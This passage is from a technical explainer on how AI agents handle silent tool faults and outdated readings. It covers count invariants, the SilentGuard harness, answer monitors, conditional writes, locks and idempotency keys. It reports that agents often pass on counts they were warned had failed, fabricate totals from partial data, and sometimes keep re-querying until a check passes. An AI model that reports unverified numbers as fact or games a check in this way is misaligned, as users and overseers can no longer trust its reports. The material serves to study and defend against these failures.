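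Some agents that recognised a plan had expired made a different error and assumed that the event had taken place. Among the answers that followed the note, 54% contained words associated with a completed event, although the user might have missed the appointment or moved it. That count includes cautious phrases such as "if you have already been", so the share of real mistakes is lower. An agent with a day-old stock count can make the same kind of error by concluding that the three kettles in Leeds have been sold, when the count's age is only a reason to doubt that they are still there.

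## Checking a result before relying on it

Nobody can check every tool result for every possible defect, so it helps to know how each kind of tool usually goes wrong. This table gives a typical reliability profile for five common channels, with the cheapest check that would expose a frequent problem:

| Property | Web search | Page fetch | Database read | File read | General API |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
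| Age | From almost current to many hours old | Live, or a stored copy that may be days old | Usually under a second behind, longer in an open snapshot | Current at the moment of reading | Depends on the caches and replicas behind it |
| Version | The page as the crawler last saved it | The page as of the last fetch | May predate the agent's own write | The last saved version, not the one open in an editor | May predate the agent's own write |
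| Wholeness | Each result may date from a different day | Can catch a site in mid-update | Whole within one query, but several queries can mix versions | Can be empty, cut short or mixed | A long list can change between pages |
| Completeness | Misses blocked and unindexed pages | May lack text that scripts load | Permissions can hide rows | A tool may return one section of a long file | May ignore a filter or shorten a page |
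| Signalling | No error for a missing page, and often no date | An error code for a failed fetch, and sometimes a retrieval time | No sign of an old value or a hidden row | A parser rejects half a JSON file but accepts half a CSV file | Often status 200 whether or not the filter worked |
| Cheapest useful check | Open the page itself with caching off | Compare the page's age with how fast the fact changes | After a write, read from the primary | Compare the number of rows with the expected number | Reject any field that the API doesn't document |

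These profiles are starting points, because two tools of the same kind can differ a lot. Each check in the last row covers only some of the defects above it. For example, reading from the primary database avoids replication lag, but it still leaves out rows the agent doesn't have permission to see.

### Timestamps, second routes and invariants

A harness can use a timestamp to check a result's age. It subtracts the as-of time from the current time and compares the difference with a limit that suits the fact, perhaps a minute for a stock level and a year for a kettle's weight. After a write, a version number is better than a timestamp because the harness can require a version at least as new as the agent's own change, even if two machines' clocks disagree. HTTP validators similarly let a client check whether its stored copy of a web page is current.

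These checks take little work and often need no extra request, but they don't test whether the result answers the question. A stock level from ten seconds ago can still cover every warehouse in the country because the API didn't apply the "Leeds" filter.

An agent can catch both old values and wrong ones by checking the same fact a second way, as long as the two ways don't share the faulty part. For example, an agent that has just moved some files can list the destination folder. An agent that has issued a refund can look for it in the payment service's records instead of a replica of the shop's orders.

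Repeating the same call is the weakest kind of second check. Dip and colleagues gave agents documentation for nine public APIs, each with one filter name slightly wrong, and 89.8% of the agents' answers were wrong. When the harness sent every request twice and showed the agent only the second reply, 89.5% were wrong, because the APIs ignored the bad name both times.

Repeating a call helps when the fault is temporary. Half of the silent faults on the ToolMaze benchmark affect only the first call to a tool, and on tasks with those faults, sending every call twice raised the success rate from 39.9% to 60.4%. But it also made the harness repeat an average of 2.36 actions per run, such as bookings, payments and messages, so a harness should repeat only calls that read data.

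The third kind of evidence is an invariant, a relation that must hold between the answers of any correctly working tool, so a harness can check it without knowing the right answer. For example, every record in a filtered list should meet the filter, and no record should appear twice. If a count stays the same when the harness changes the filter from "human" to "mouse", the API has probably ignored the filter. Dip and colleagues surveyed 15 APIs and found that this last test, the value swap, caught 26 of the 28 wrong filter names that the servers had ignored.

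They also read the documentation of 13 public APIs and found that 61 of 84 operations allowed at least one exact check of this kind. These included all 43 operations that search or list records, but only 5 of the 16 that look up a single record by its identifier.

### The count identity

Suppose an agent asks a catalogue of tissue samples how many are both human and from the liver. Every human sample either comes from the liver or doesn't, so the two groups must add up to all the human samples. Writing N for the count that the API returns:

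N(human and liver) + N(human and not liver) = N(human)

Dip and colleagues call this the count identity. To use it, the harness sends two more queries after the agent's own and compares the numbers. If the catalogue has 150 human samples, 40 of them from the liver, the check gives these results:

| What the API does | Human | Human and liver | Human and not liver | Sum of the last two | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
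| Works correctly | 150 | 40 | 110 | 150 | Passes |
| Ignores the tissue filter | 150 | 150 | 150 | 300 | Fails |
| Adds one to every count | 151 | 41 | 111 | 152 | Fails |
| Answers from yesterday's copy | 148 | 38 | 110 | 148 | Passes |
| Hides 30 samples from this account | 120 | 30 | 90 | 120 | Passes |

The harness has to repeat the test for each condition in the query. Suppose the catalogue holds 400 samples, 90 of them from the liver, and the API ignores the species filter instead. The test above then compares 90 + 310 with 400 and passes. A test of the species condition adds the counts of human and non-human liver samples and compares the sum with the count of all liver samples. The API returns 90 for all three counts, so the test compares 90 + 90 with 90 and fails.

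A query with three conditions therefore needs six extra requests. Dip and colleagues reduced this number by testing the conditions in random order and stopping at the first failure. This caught the same share of faulty results, 97.2%, with an average of 2.3 extra requests for each faulty result.

The method cannot detect the errors in the last two rows of the table. Yesterday's copy lacks two liver samples that a laboratory added this morning, but its counts are still consistent, because 38 + 110 = 148. The identity only tests whether the API's answers agree with each other, so more queries to that copy would not show that it is out of date. Similarly, samples that permissions hide from the agent's account are missing from all three counts. A harness that needs a current count also has to check a timestamp or version.

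The check can also fail when nothing is wrong with the count. If the laboratory adds a human liver sample after the agent's query, the harness may compare 40 + 110 with 151. Missing values cause a similar problem. If ten human samples have no tissue recorded, a database may leave them out of both "liver" and "not liver", and the two counts add up to 140 instead of 150. The harness would then need a third query for samples with no recorded tissue, which Dip and colleagues' version doesn't make. The identity held in all 25 of their live queries to real APIs, but that is a small sample.

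### A warning compared with a withheld count

Dip and colleagues built these checks into SilentGuard, a harness that controls what an agent can do with a suspect result. If a result fails an exact check, SilentGuard sends the request again. If the second reply also fails, it removes the count and tells the agent to try a different query or answer that the count can't be determined. It rejects any final answer containing a count that hasn't passed, and after two rejections it answers "cannot be determined" itself.

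They tested it on a catalogue of 400 artificial records. Each of 36 tasks asked how many records met two or three conditions, and the server had one of six built-in faults, such as ignoring a filter or treating "and" as "or". The fault repeated on every call. The server returned only counts, so an agent couldn't discover the problem by reading the records. Seven open models, whose trained weights anyone can download, attempted every task twice:

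| What the harness did | Wrong answers with a fault | Lowest and highest model | Correct answers without a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0% | 32% to 87% | 84.9% |
| Warned the agent when a count failed the check | 70.1% | 19% to 87% | 86.3% |
| Warned the agent and let it answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 0% to 59% | 83.5% |
| Withheld the count | 1.7% | 0% to 4% | 84.9% |

In the experiments on unaided agents, many seemed not to notice silent faults. Here the harness told the agents that a count had failed, but most still reported that count as the number the task asked for. They evidently noticed the warning, because their stated confidence averaged 0.43 after one, compared with 1.00 when there was no fault, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning.

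Letting agents say that they couldn't determine the count made a large difference, but only with a warning. Without any check, a general prompt that urged caution and offered the same option left 73.3% of answers wrong. Even with both the option and the warning, the result depended heavily on the model.

In another comparison, Dip and colleagues separated the effect of the evidence from the effect of the power to block a result. They had a language model judge each count, with or without seeing the results of the extra queries. In half of the tests the judge only advised the agent, and in the other half the harness blocked any count the judge rejected.

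| What the judge saw | Wrong answers when it advised | Wrong answers when the harness blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Only the request and the reply | 71.7% | 70.8% |
| The extra queries as well | 71.2% | 6.1% |

Blocking flagged counts was useless when the judge had no evidence beyond the count itself, because a wrong count looks the same as a correct one. With the extra queries, the judge flagged 82.4% of the runs with a fault, but agents that received the flag only as advice still reported the flagged count in 77.4% of those runs.

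SilentGuard's 1.7% is partly a result of its design, because it accepts only counts that have passed a check. SilentGuard also has an advantage on this benchmark, because Dip and colleagues wrote both and the count identity responds to all six faults. The comparison is still informative about warnings, because the agents that ignored them had the same check.

Hiding failed counts from the agent also reduced wrong answers. In one variant, the harness accepted only counts that had passed the check but left the failed count visible, and wrong answers rose to 8.8%. About half of them came from agents that kept sending new queries until one passed and then reported its count.

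### Stronger models

Dip and colleagues also ran the test on three models from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family. Without a check, these did about as badly as the open models:

| Wrong answers with a fault | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 89.4% | 62.3% | 59.0% |
| Warning | 11.3% | 53.9% | 63.2% |
| Warning and permission to answer "cannot be determined" | 2.3% | 35.9% | 45.1% |
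| Count withheld | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.4% |

Sol was wrong most often without help and benefited most from a warning. A developer who used only Sol might therefore decide that a warning with permission to abstain is enough, but switching to Luna with the same prompt would raise the rate of wrong answers from 2.3% to 45.1%.

The warnings also lowered accuracy on tasks without a fault. On those tasks, the three models averaged 92.1% with no check, 71.8% with warnings, 78.7% with warnings and permission, and 98.1% with SilentGuard. When Dip and colleagues told the models to run the count identity themselves, wrong answers under a fault fell to 4.5%, but accuracy on tasks without a fault dropped to 20.4%. The models apparently refused to answer most of the time, so a check that works when the harness runs it may work badly as an instruction to the model.

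These runs are harder to verify than the others. They took place on an internal platform at Genentech, a biotechnology company where some of the researchers work, and its rules prevent the researchers from releasing the logs. Dip and colleagues also added these runs after the main experiments, without writing down predictions first.

### Results on real APIs

On the nine public APIs with slightly wrong documentation, SilentGuard reduced the open models' wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3%. Correct answers rose from 3.5% to 69.5%, so the agents usually recovered here instead of giving up. For the three GPT-5.6 models, wrong answers fell from 57.8% to 8.9%.

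Most of the gain came from comparing each request with the API's published list of fields before sending it, and little came from the count identity. With the field check alone, 21.0% of answers were still wrong. When the harness rejected a misnamed field, it returned the list of permitted fields, where the agent could usually find the right name.

The method worked much less well where filters go inside the search text, as in NCBI's "human[orgn]". A list of fields doesn't explain how to write that text. Three of the four APIs that the researchers chose before they finished SilentGuard work this way. On those four, 38.6% of answers were still wrong, compared with 7.4% on the five APIs they added later.

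Dip and colleagues later replayed 60 of these wrong answers and found that the count identity would have caught 8. In 14 cases the agent had dropped one of the conditions, which left nothing to compare. In the other 38 the numbers added up, because the agent had sent a different query, such as a search for a plain word instead of a value in a particular field, and the API answered that query consistently. An invariant tests whether the tool answered the request it received, so it can't show that the agent asked for the wrong thing.

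Another test used a correct field name with a wrong date format. iNaturalist ignored the date and returned the unfiltered count. Agents whose only check was the list of fields were wrong every time. SilentGuard's value swap reduced wrong answers to 20.0%, but only 2.9% of answers were correct and 77.1% were "cannot be determined". Four of the seven wrong answers got through because somebody had added or removed an observation between the two queries, which changed the count slightly, as a working filter would have.

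### The price of abstaining

In the catalogue test, SilentGuard mostly replaced wrong answers with no answer. When there was a fault, 95.8% of its answers were "cannot be determined", and correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. Agents without a check could be right despite a fault because some faults didn't change the number in question. One fault broke only queries containing "not", so the agent's own count could be correct while the harness's extra queries were wrong. SilentGuard then withheld a correct answer.

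Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a missing answer counts as zero, SilentGuard loses 14.0 points of correct answers and avoids 72.3 points of wrong ones, so it comes out ahead when a wrong answer costs more than

(16.4 − 2.4) / (74.0 − 1.7) ≈ 0.19

times what a correct answer is worth. Almost any business use would meet that condition.

The trade-off between preventing wrong answers and losing correct ones is different for faults that the designers hadn't planned for. Dip and colleagues wrote six such faults after finishing SilentGuard and ran the harness on them without a model. Wrong answers fell from 61.1% to 24.5% and correct ones from 38.9% to 19.0%, so SilentGuard is worth using if a wrong answer does more than 0.54 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. In a version where the agents had to list the matching records instead of counting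 them, this break-even ratio was 1.9 for new faults.

Most calls in a working system have no fault, so the overall loss is smaller. Dip and colleagues estimated the results for a mix of tasks in which a quarter meet a fault. Out of 1,000 tasks, an agent without a check would give about 680 correct answers and 220 wrong ones, and leave 100 tasks unanswered. SilentGuard would give about 650 correct answers and 20 wrong ones, and leave 330 unanswered. It also takes 18.9 seconds per faulty run, compared with 9.2 without a check, and uses nearly three times as many tokens.

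A harness could try to work out the right number instead of withholding the wrong one. Dip and colleagues tested this too, with a version that recalculated each failed count by other routes and released the result if it passed a check. On the faults they had designed it for, 57.3% of its answers were correct and 3.0% were wrong. On the six new faults, it gave 79 correct answers and 102 wrong ones, while SilentGuard gave 41 correct and 53 wrong on the same tasks. The recalculating version marked 49 of its 102 wrong answers as verified. Its other routes went through the same broken API, so they weren't independent.

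### Checking the final answer

SilentGuard tests each result as it arrives. A harness can also wait until the agent has an answer and compare it with what the tools returned. Kaynar and colleagues did this with a monitor that has two parts. A second and stronger language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reviews the agent's work after each step once an error has appeared, and it can send up to five corrections. Before the agent submits its answer, the monitor then goes through a series of checks:

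1. If the answer is a sum, an average or a count, a program recalculates it from the rows the agent received.
2. Otherwise the program looks for the answer's main values in the tool results and objects if none of them appears.
3. If the answer contains no value to check, the monitor asks the agent to state its result again.
4. The language model checks whether the answer addresses the original question.

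The recalculation has to come before the search for values in the tool results, because a correct total may not appear in any of them. The agent can revise its answer once after an objection, so a mistaken objection doesn't necessarily spoil a good answer.

The monitor reduced fabricated answers from 17.3% to 10.8% and raised correct ones from 45.6% to 56.3%. Unlike SilentGuard in the catalogue test, it helped agents recover, partly because every task had another way to get the data. The benefit varied by model. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of fabricated answers fell by 6.9 percentage points, but its rate of correct answers also fell, by 5.7 points. The monitor added an average of 6.4 model calls per run.

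The monitor was weakest on partial data, where agents fabricated most often. Fabrication there fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The monitor never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with this fault, because it is triggered by errors and a shortened table doesn't produce one. The final checks were little better. The agent that reported $32,000 in revenue from half of the rows had added those rows correctly, so recalculating the sum from them would give the same total. Comparing the number of rows with the expected number would have shown that some were missing.

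### Learned rules and reminders

When no exact invariant is available, an agent can use Outcome Monitors (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026), a method that learns rules from earlier sound results. Dip and colleagues, who ran their own version of it, say the rules check, for example, whether a field is present, whether a price is positive and whether one date comes before another. If a result breaks a rule, the agent gets a warning, which it may ignore.

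In the catalogue test, warning about suspect results left 72.2% of answers wrong, and blocking those results left 70.9% wrong. The rules had almost nothing to detect, because a count of 150 is as ordinary as a count of 40. They responded in 3.5% of runs with a fault and in 6.2% of runs without one. Outcome Monitors did better on ToolMaze, where wrong values are more varied. Agents using it completed 30.5% of tasks with a silent fault, compared with 23.2% when they had only a written checklist. Panthi and Abdelfattah might have set up their method differently, so these figures may understate its performance.

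The State Checker, which Zhang and colleagues tested on their RITE benchmark, instructs the agent to treat every tool result as possibly unreliable and to consider whether it needs verification before using it. They reran about half of the benchmark's cases on three models with this extra step. All three models noticed more errors and called the original tool again more often, with GLM-5.2 repeating calls more than three times as often as before. The number of completed tasks rose only modestly, and Claude Opus 4.8 completed no more than before.

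These conditions favoured the reminder, because RITE always returns the correct value when an agent calls the original tool again. If the fault persisted, an agent that followed the reminder perfectly would get the same wrong value again and might trust it more.

Simpler reminders helped even less in tasks with several steps. Kraishan's one-line reminder made no clear difference. In Dip and colleagues' test, 72.3% of answers were still wrong when the agent had a checklist, and 73.8% were wrong when its own model reviewed each call before it ran.

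The studies used different tasks and measures, so the last column of this table shows the direction and rough size of each effect, not a ranking:

| Method | Evidence | Who decides | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder to check each result | None beyond the result itself | The agent | Noticed wrong values in 59.6% of trials, compared with 60.6% |
| State Checker | Whatever the agent looks up | The agent | More errors noticed, few more tasks completed |
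| Outcome Monitors | Rules learned from earlier results | The agent, after a warning | Wrong counts fell from 74.0% to 72.2% |
| Kaynar and colleagues' monitor | The tool results already received | The agent, after an objection | Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8% |
| SilentGuard | Extra queries to the same tool | The harness | Wrong counts fell from 74.0% to 1.7% |

### Whether the harness or the model should decide

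The best argument for letting the harness decide is consistency. A developer can test a rule in ordinary code and expect it to work the same way after the model changes. With warnings, by contrast, the share of wrong answers in the catalogue test ranged from 19% to 87% depending on the model. Kraishan likewise advises checking values when they enter the agent's context. Once a wrong number is in the context, later steps can use it.

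If a harness withholds a sound result, the model can't undo the harm. An early version of Kaynar and colleagues' monitor simply asked a language model whether each answer was fabricated. Of its 118 objections, 46 were to wrong answers and 39 to correct ones. A harness that treated those objections as final would have discarded almost as many correct answers as wrong ones. The model may also have information that a rule doesn't take into account. For example, a price of zero breaks the rule that prices are positive, but the agent may have read that the shop is giving the kettle away.

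Much of the disagreement goes away if the response to a failed check depends on how often that check is wrong. SilentGuard estimates the false-alarm rate of a learned rule as 1 / (n + 2), where n is the number of sound results on which the rule has held. It withholds a result only if the estimate is 1% or less, which requires at least 98 sound results, and otherwise gives a warning. No rule in the ToolMaze runs had more than 52, so SilentGuard only gave warnings there. When Dip and colleagues made it withhold those results instead, agents completed 32.1% of tasks, compared with 33.5% with warnings, a difference too small to show which approach is better.

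SilentGuard assumes that exact checks never give a false alarm, which isn't safe for data that changes quickly. Suppose the three queries of a count identity take two seconds and a relevant record changes every ten seconds on average. If the changes are random, the chance of one during the test is 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18%. If the harness repeats the test once, the chance of a false alarm both times is about 3%, which is still above SilentGuard's limit for withholding a result. For a catalogue that changes this quickly, the harness should run all three queries on one database snapshot or give a warning rather than withhold the result.

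The harness can decide whether a value is usable and still leave other decisions to the model. On the real APIs, the harness rejected the misnamed filters, and the agents then read the list of permitted fields and rewrote their queries. This division works because a program is good at rejecting invalid filters and a language model is good at rewriting the query. The agent also needs to be allowed to report that it found no reliable answer, or it may supply a number anyway.

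When a result passes a check, the harness should report to the agent which check it passed. If the count identity holds, the harness can report "the filter worked". "Verified" would suggest that the count is also current, but yesterday's count of 38 liver samples would pass the same check.

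## Acting when the last reading may be out of date

A result that passes every check can still go out of date before the agent uses it. The shop's agent may read a stock of 3 from the main database, spend 40 seconds writing a reply, and promise a kettle that another customer has since bought. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. *Mind the Gap* (2025) defines it for agents as reading or validating something in one step, then acting on it in the next on the assumption that nothing has changed. An attacker can exploit the gap, but an ordinary program does the same damage if it changes the data at the wrong moment.

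*Mind the Gap* also includes a benchmark of 66 tasks in which a later tool call depends on an earlier reading. According to a survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), combining prompt rewriting, monitoring for changes and merging tool calls reduced the share of runs with such a flaw from 12% to 8%.

A reading can also go out of date within a single step. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) studies agents that operate a web browser, where the page may change after the agent chooses what to click but before the click takes effect. If a banner loads at the top of the shop's page and pushes everything down, a click meant for "Track order" may land on "Cancel order".

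### The lost update

When two agents act on the same reading, one can erase the other's work. Suppose a customer has £100 of store credit, and two agents are handling purchases of £30 and £20:

| Step | Agent A | Agent B | Balance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads £100 | | £100 |
| 2 | | Reads £100 | £100 |
| 3 | Writes 100 − 30 = £70 | | £70 |
| 4 | | Writes 100 − 20 = £80 | £80 |

The balance should be £50, but if B writes before A, it ends at £70. Both agents read the correct balance and subtracted correctly, and neither got an error.

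Letting the database do the subtraction would avoid this, as in the earlier stock example. But many tools accept only a complete new value, such as the full text of a document, so they need another safeguard.

### Conditional writes

A database can support conditional writes by giving each record a version number that goes up with every change. Agent B's request then becomes "set the balance to 80 if the version is still 7". This is called compare-and-set, and the database does the comparison and the write as one indivisible step.

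HTTP offers the same protection through the ETag, the label that caches use to check their copies. Fielding, an editor of the 2014 standard for conditional requests, listed preventing lost updates as one use of such requests. In an example from OpenStack, an open-source cloud software project, two clients fetch the same resource and both get the ETag "red57". To change the resource, a client sends this tag back in the `If-Match` header. Once one change has succeeded, the resource has a new tag, so a second change that still carries "red57" fails with status 412, "Precondition Failed".

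http.dev's *If-Match* advises clients to respond to a 412 by fetching the resource again, applying the change to its current state and sending the result with the new tag. Agent B would read £70, subtract 20 and write £50. If B merely attached the new tag to its old request, it would write £80, and the condition would pass.

Comparing versions is safer than comparing values. If a clerk cancels an order and reopens it with a different delivery address, its status is "open" both before and after, but its version has changed.

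The condition helps only if the server enforces it. In a 2025 discussion among HTTP developers, one participant argued that the rules for processing a condition bind only servers that support it. In *Response for unsupported conditional request*, Mike (2025) asked whether this meant a server could safely ignore `If-Match`, and why the standard didn't say so. A server that ignored it could overwrite someone's work and return a success code, much like the APIs that ignore filters. A developer can test for this by trying to change a harmless record with a deliberately wrong tag.

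Clients may also omit the tag. NHS Wales' *Concurrency control*, a guideline for API designers, recommends requiring a tag for resources that several clients might change at once, and using status 428 to reject requests that lack one.

Another limit is that an ETag protects only the resource it came from. *Agentic State Transfer* (2026), a web protocol proposal, describes an article available as a web page and, at a different address, as structured data. An agent that reads the page can't use the page's ETag as a condition for changing the data. A stock database also can't block an email, so an agent should reserve a kettle with a conditional write before it emails the customer to promise one.

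### How a coding agent handles changed files

Anthropic's *Tools reference* for Claude Code, its coding agent, describes a similar safeguard for files. Before version 2.1.208, Claude Code refused any edit to a file that had changed on disk since Claude last read it. Now it allows the edit if the text Claude wants to replace matches the current file exactly and unambiguously, and if Claude Code can read the file without asking for permission. Otherwise, Claude has to read the file again before editing it.

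The old rule blocked many harmless edits. If a formatter changed line 400, Claude couldn't correct a spelling mistake on line 12 without rereading the file. The new rule allows that edit, but it checks only that the text being replaced hasn't changed. Suppose a colleague changes the calculation of an order's total to include tax, and Claude, which hasn't seen that change, edits a line further down to add tax to the total. Claude's line still matches, so the edit goes through and the shop charges tax twice. The tool's result includes a notice that the file has other changes, so Claude can reread it before making further edits that depend on them, but the notice arrives after the tax edit has been made.

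Overwriting a whole file is riskier because there is no quoted text to match. Since version 2.1.228, newer models can overwrite some existing files without having read them in the current session, so they have no earlier reading of those files to compare with.

### Locks

A lock stops other agents from using data while one agent works on it. Agent A takes the lock, reads a balance of £100, changes it to £70 and releases the lock. Only then can agent B read the balance. A crashed agent might never release its lock, so most locks expire after a set time. A lock that expires is called a lease.

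Kleppmann's (2016) critique of Redlock, a locking method, explains how a lease can fail. A program takes the lease and pauses for longer than the lease lasts. A second program takes over, then the first resumes and writes as if its lease were still valid. Checking the lease just before writing doesn't solve this, because the pause may come between the check and the write. The network can also delay the request, as in a GitHub incident where messages took about 90 seconds to arrive.

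Kleppmann had to argue that such pauses happen in ordinary programs, but they are routine for agents. A 30-second lease can easily run out while a model is writing or a user is deciding whether to approve an action.

His remedy is a fencing token, a number that goes up each time a program takes the lock. The first program gets 33 and the second gets 34. Once the storage system has processed a write with token 34, it rejects any later write with 33.

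Checking tokens only on writes can still lose an update, depending on the order of events. Suppose agent A holds token 33 and has read £100 when its lease expires. Agent B takes the lock with token 34 and also reads £100. If A's write of £70 arrives before B has written anything, the storage system has not yet received token 34, so it accepts A's write. B then writes £80, overwriting the record of A's purchase. If B had sent its token with the read as well, the storage system would have rejected A's write. Kleppmann recommends sending a token with every access under the lock, which covers this case.

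The developers of etcd, which other programs use to coordinate locks, also warn that a lease is not enough unless the storage system checks tokens. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created Redlock, disputed Kleppmann's critique. According to *The Redlock Algorithm*, the two disagree about whether Redlock's timing checks are good enough in practice, but both accept that fencing tokens give a stronger guarantee where the storage system supports them. Kleppmann says that Redlock assumes pauses much shorter than the lease, which is hard to defend for an agent.

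A lock that occasionally fails may be acceptable if it only stops two agents from doing the same research, but not if it protects a customer's balance. A lock also has no effect on a program that doesn't check for it, such as an old inventory screen that a clerk still uses.

### Idempotency keys

Conditional writes can cause errors when a reply gets lost. Suppose agent B reads £70 and successfully writes £50, but the confirmation never arrives. B sends the same request again and gets a 412, because its own first write changed the version. If B assumes that another agent made the change, it follows the usual advice and reads the value again. It gets £50, subtracts £20 a second time and writes £30, so the customer pays twice for the same purchase.

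An idempotency key prevents this if the client attaches the same unique label to every attempt. Jena and Dalal (2025), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, propose common rules for such keys, which payment companies including Stripe and Adyen already use:

| What the server receives | What the server should do |
|---|---|
| A new key | Carry out the request |
| The same key and request, after the first attempt has finished | Return the first result, whether success or error |
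| The same key and request, while the first attempt is still running | Return a 409 error |
| The same key with a different request | Return a 422 error |

The text is a working draft of a standard. According to the draft, a client can't assume an unfamiliar server will respect the key.

The key has to identify the intended action, not the tool call. In the double refund, the agent found no refund and decided to issue one, so a harness that created a new key for every call would have let both payments through. A key based on the customer's return number would have been the same both times. Even then, the model might write "Kettle refund" in the note field on one attempt and "Refund for green kettle" on the next. A server that compares the whole request would return a 422 error and stop the second payment, but the agent might wrongly take the error to mean that the refund had failed.

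Servers may delete idempotency keys after a while and then treat a retry as a new request. The stored reply can also go out of date. If a clerk reverses a refund an hour after the agent issues it, a retry may still return "refunded". A key also doesn't make an action correct. If a clerk has already refunded the order by hand, the key won't stop the agent from refunding it again, but it will stop retries from repeating the agent's refund.

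### Reading back the result

After a write, the agent can read the record from a source that is guaranteed to show the change, such as the primary database or a replica that has already applied it. This is useful when the agent doesn't receive a reply to its write.

However, reading a balance back after writing it doesn't reveal a lost update. Agent B writes £80, reads £80 and concludes that the balance is correct, although it has just erased agent A's purchase. A list of the customer's purchases would be better evidence, because B could check that the balance equals the starting £100 minus the total of those purchases.

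When an agent can't find its change, the request may also be still in transit. If the network delays a write by 90 seconds, an agent that checks after 10 seconds finds nothing, and the write arrives later. The agent should therefore retry with the same idempotency key instead of treating the action as if it never happened.

### The AWS disruption of October 2025

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a major outage that began with an outdated check. The system involved was ordinary automation, but an AI agent that checks once and then works through a long list could fail in the same way.

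A program that wants to connect to DynamoDB first looks up its network address in DNS, the internet's directory of addresses. At AWS, a program called the Planner regularly produced new plans for these DNS records. Three independent copies of another program, the Enactor, applied them. Before applying a plan, an Enactor checked once that it was newer than the previous one, and then it updated each of the service's addresses in turn. On the night of 19 October, this went wrong in four steps:

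1. One Enactor had unusually long delays and had to retry several updates.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address for the region and replaced the newer plan with its much older one. Its check had been correct at the start but was now out of date.
4. The second Enactor ran its clean-up, which deleted plans much older than the one it had just applied, including the one now in use.

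The deletion removed every network address for DynamoDB's main entry point in Northern Virginia. It also left every Enactor unable to update the records, so engineers had to repair them by hand. The failure began at 11:48 pm Pacific time and AWS restored the records by 2:25 am, but problems in other services lasted until 2:20 pm.

Each update was a transaction, which kept the Enactors from producing a mixture of two plans but didn't stop an old plan from replacing a newer one. Comparing the plans in the same transaction as the update would probably have prevented the overwrite. AWS promised to fix the fault and add protections against incorrect plans, but gave no details. The clean-up had a similar flaw, because it judged from a plan's age that it was no longer in use.

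The delay should also have prompted another check. Enactors have to retry when another Enactor is updating the same address, so repeated retries suggest that the records are changing. An agent whose write keeps failing should likewise suspect that the data is changing.

During the outage, a silent failure also locked legitimate users out of the AWS Support Center, so they couldn't open support cases. AWS had designed the Support Center to bypass a system holding account data if that system returned unsuccessful responses. The system returned invalid responses instead, so the bypass never started.

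### When to read again

Reading again takes time and money, so an agent needs a rule for when to do it. Let P be the probability that the last reading is outdated in a way that matters, L the loss from acting on an outdated reading, and c the cost of another read. The agent should read again when

P × L > c

If a read costs £0.01 and a mistake costs £200, the threshold for P is 0.01 / 200 = 0.00005, or one in 20,000. The staleness formula for cached pages then gives the age at which a reading crosses the threshold. The last column shows the same calculation for a minor mistake that costs only £0.10:

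| Average time between changes | Maximum age if a mistake costs £200 | Maximum age if a mistake costs £0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 0.06 seconds | 2 minutes |
| 1 day | 4 seconds | 2.5 hours |
| 10 days | 43 seconds | 25 hours |
| 1 year | 26 minutes | 38 days |

With £200 at stake, an agent should nearly always read again just before it acts, though the new reading also starts to age. Suppose the stock changes every 20 minutes on average and the agent's reading is 10 minutes old. There is a 39% chance that the reading is outdated, so the expected loss is about £79. If the agent reads again and acts 5 seconds later, the expected loss falls to £0.83. The extra read is well worth making because it costs only a penny. More reads can't reduce the remaining 83p unless the agent also acts faster, but a conditional write can remove it if the shop's system supports one.

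The rule assumes that the new read reaches the source. Claude Code's web fetch tool keeps each response for 15 minutes by default, so an agent that fetches a price at 10:00 and again at 10:10 can get the same copy twice. The second read is then worth nothing, however much is at stake. DNS records can also be cached. After AWS repaired its records at 2:25 am, some customers had to wait until as late as 2:40 for their cached copies to expire. If a read has probability q of reaching the source, the left side of the rule becomes roughly q × P × L. With P at 0.0001 and L at £200, a read that is certain to reach the source saves £0.02 on average and is worth its cost, but a read with q at 0.4 saves only £0.008, which is less than it costs.

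The agent may also not know how often the fact changes. Suppose it has checked a record 100 times, at equal intervals, and never seen a change. The chance of a change in the next interval could still reasonably be as high as 3%, which is 600 times the threshold of one in 20,000. It would take about 60,000 checks without a change to be 95% confident that the chance is below that threshold. When the rate is unknown and a mistake is expensive, the agent should pay the penny to check again.

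Expected losses are also a poor guide to irreversible harm. A shop can absorb an occasional £200 mistake because such losses average out over thousands of orders, but it might not survive losing its only copy of its customer records. Valuing that loss at £2 million would lower the threshold to one in 200 million. Even for a fact that changes once a year, the chance of a change would cross that threshold in 0.16 seconds, which is faster than any agent can read and act.

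A better approach is to make the action reversible or limit its effect. The agent could move the records to a holding folder for 30 days instead of deleting them. If a person has to approve the deletion, the agent should read the records again after the approval, because the wait gives them more time to change. During the AWS outage, misleading health checks caused load balancers, which spread traffic across machines, to remove healthy machines from service. AWS is now adding a cap on how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail.
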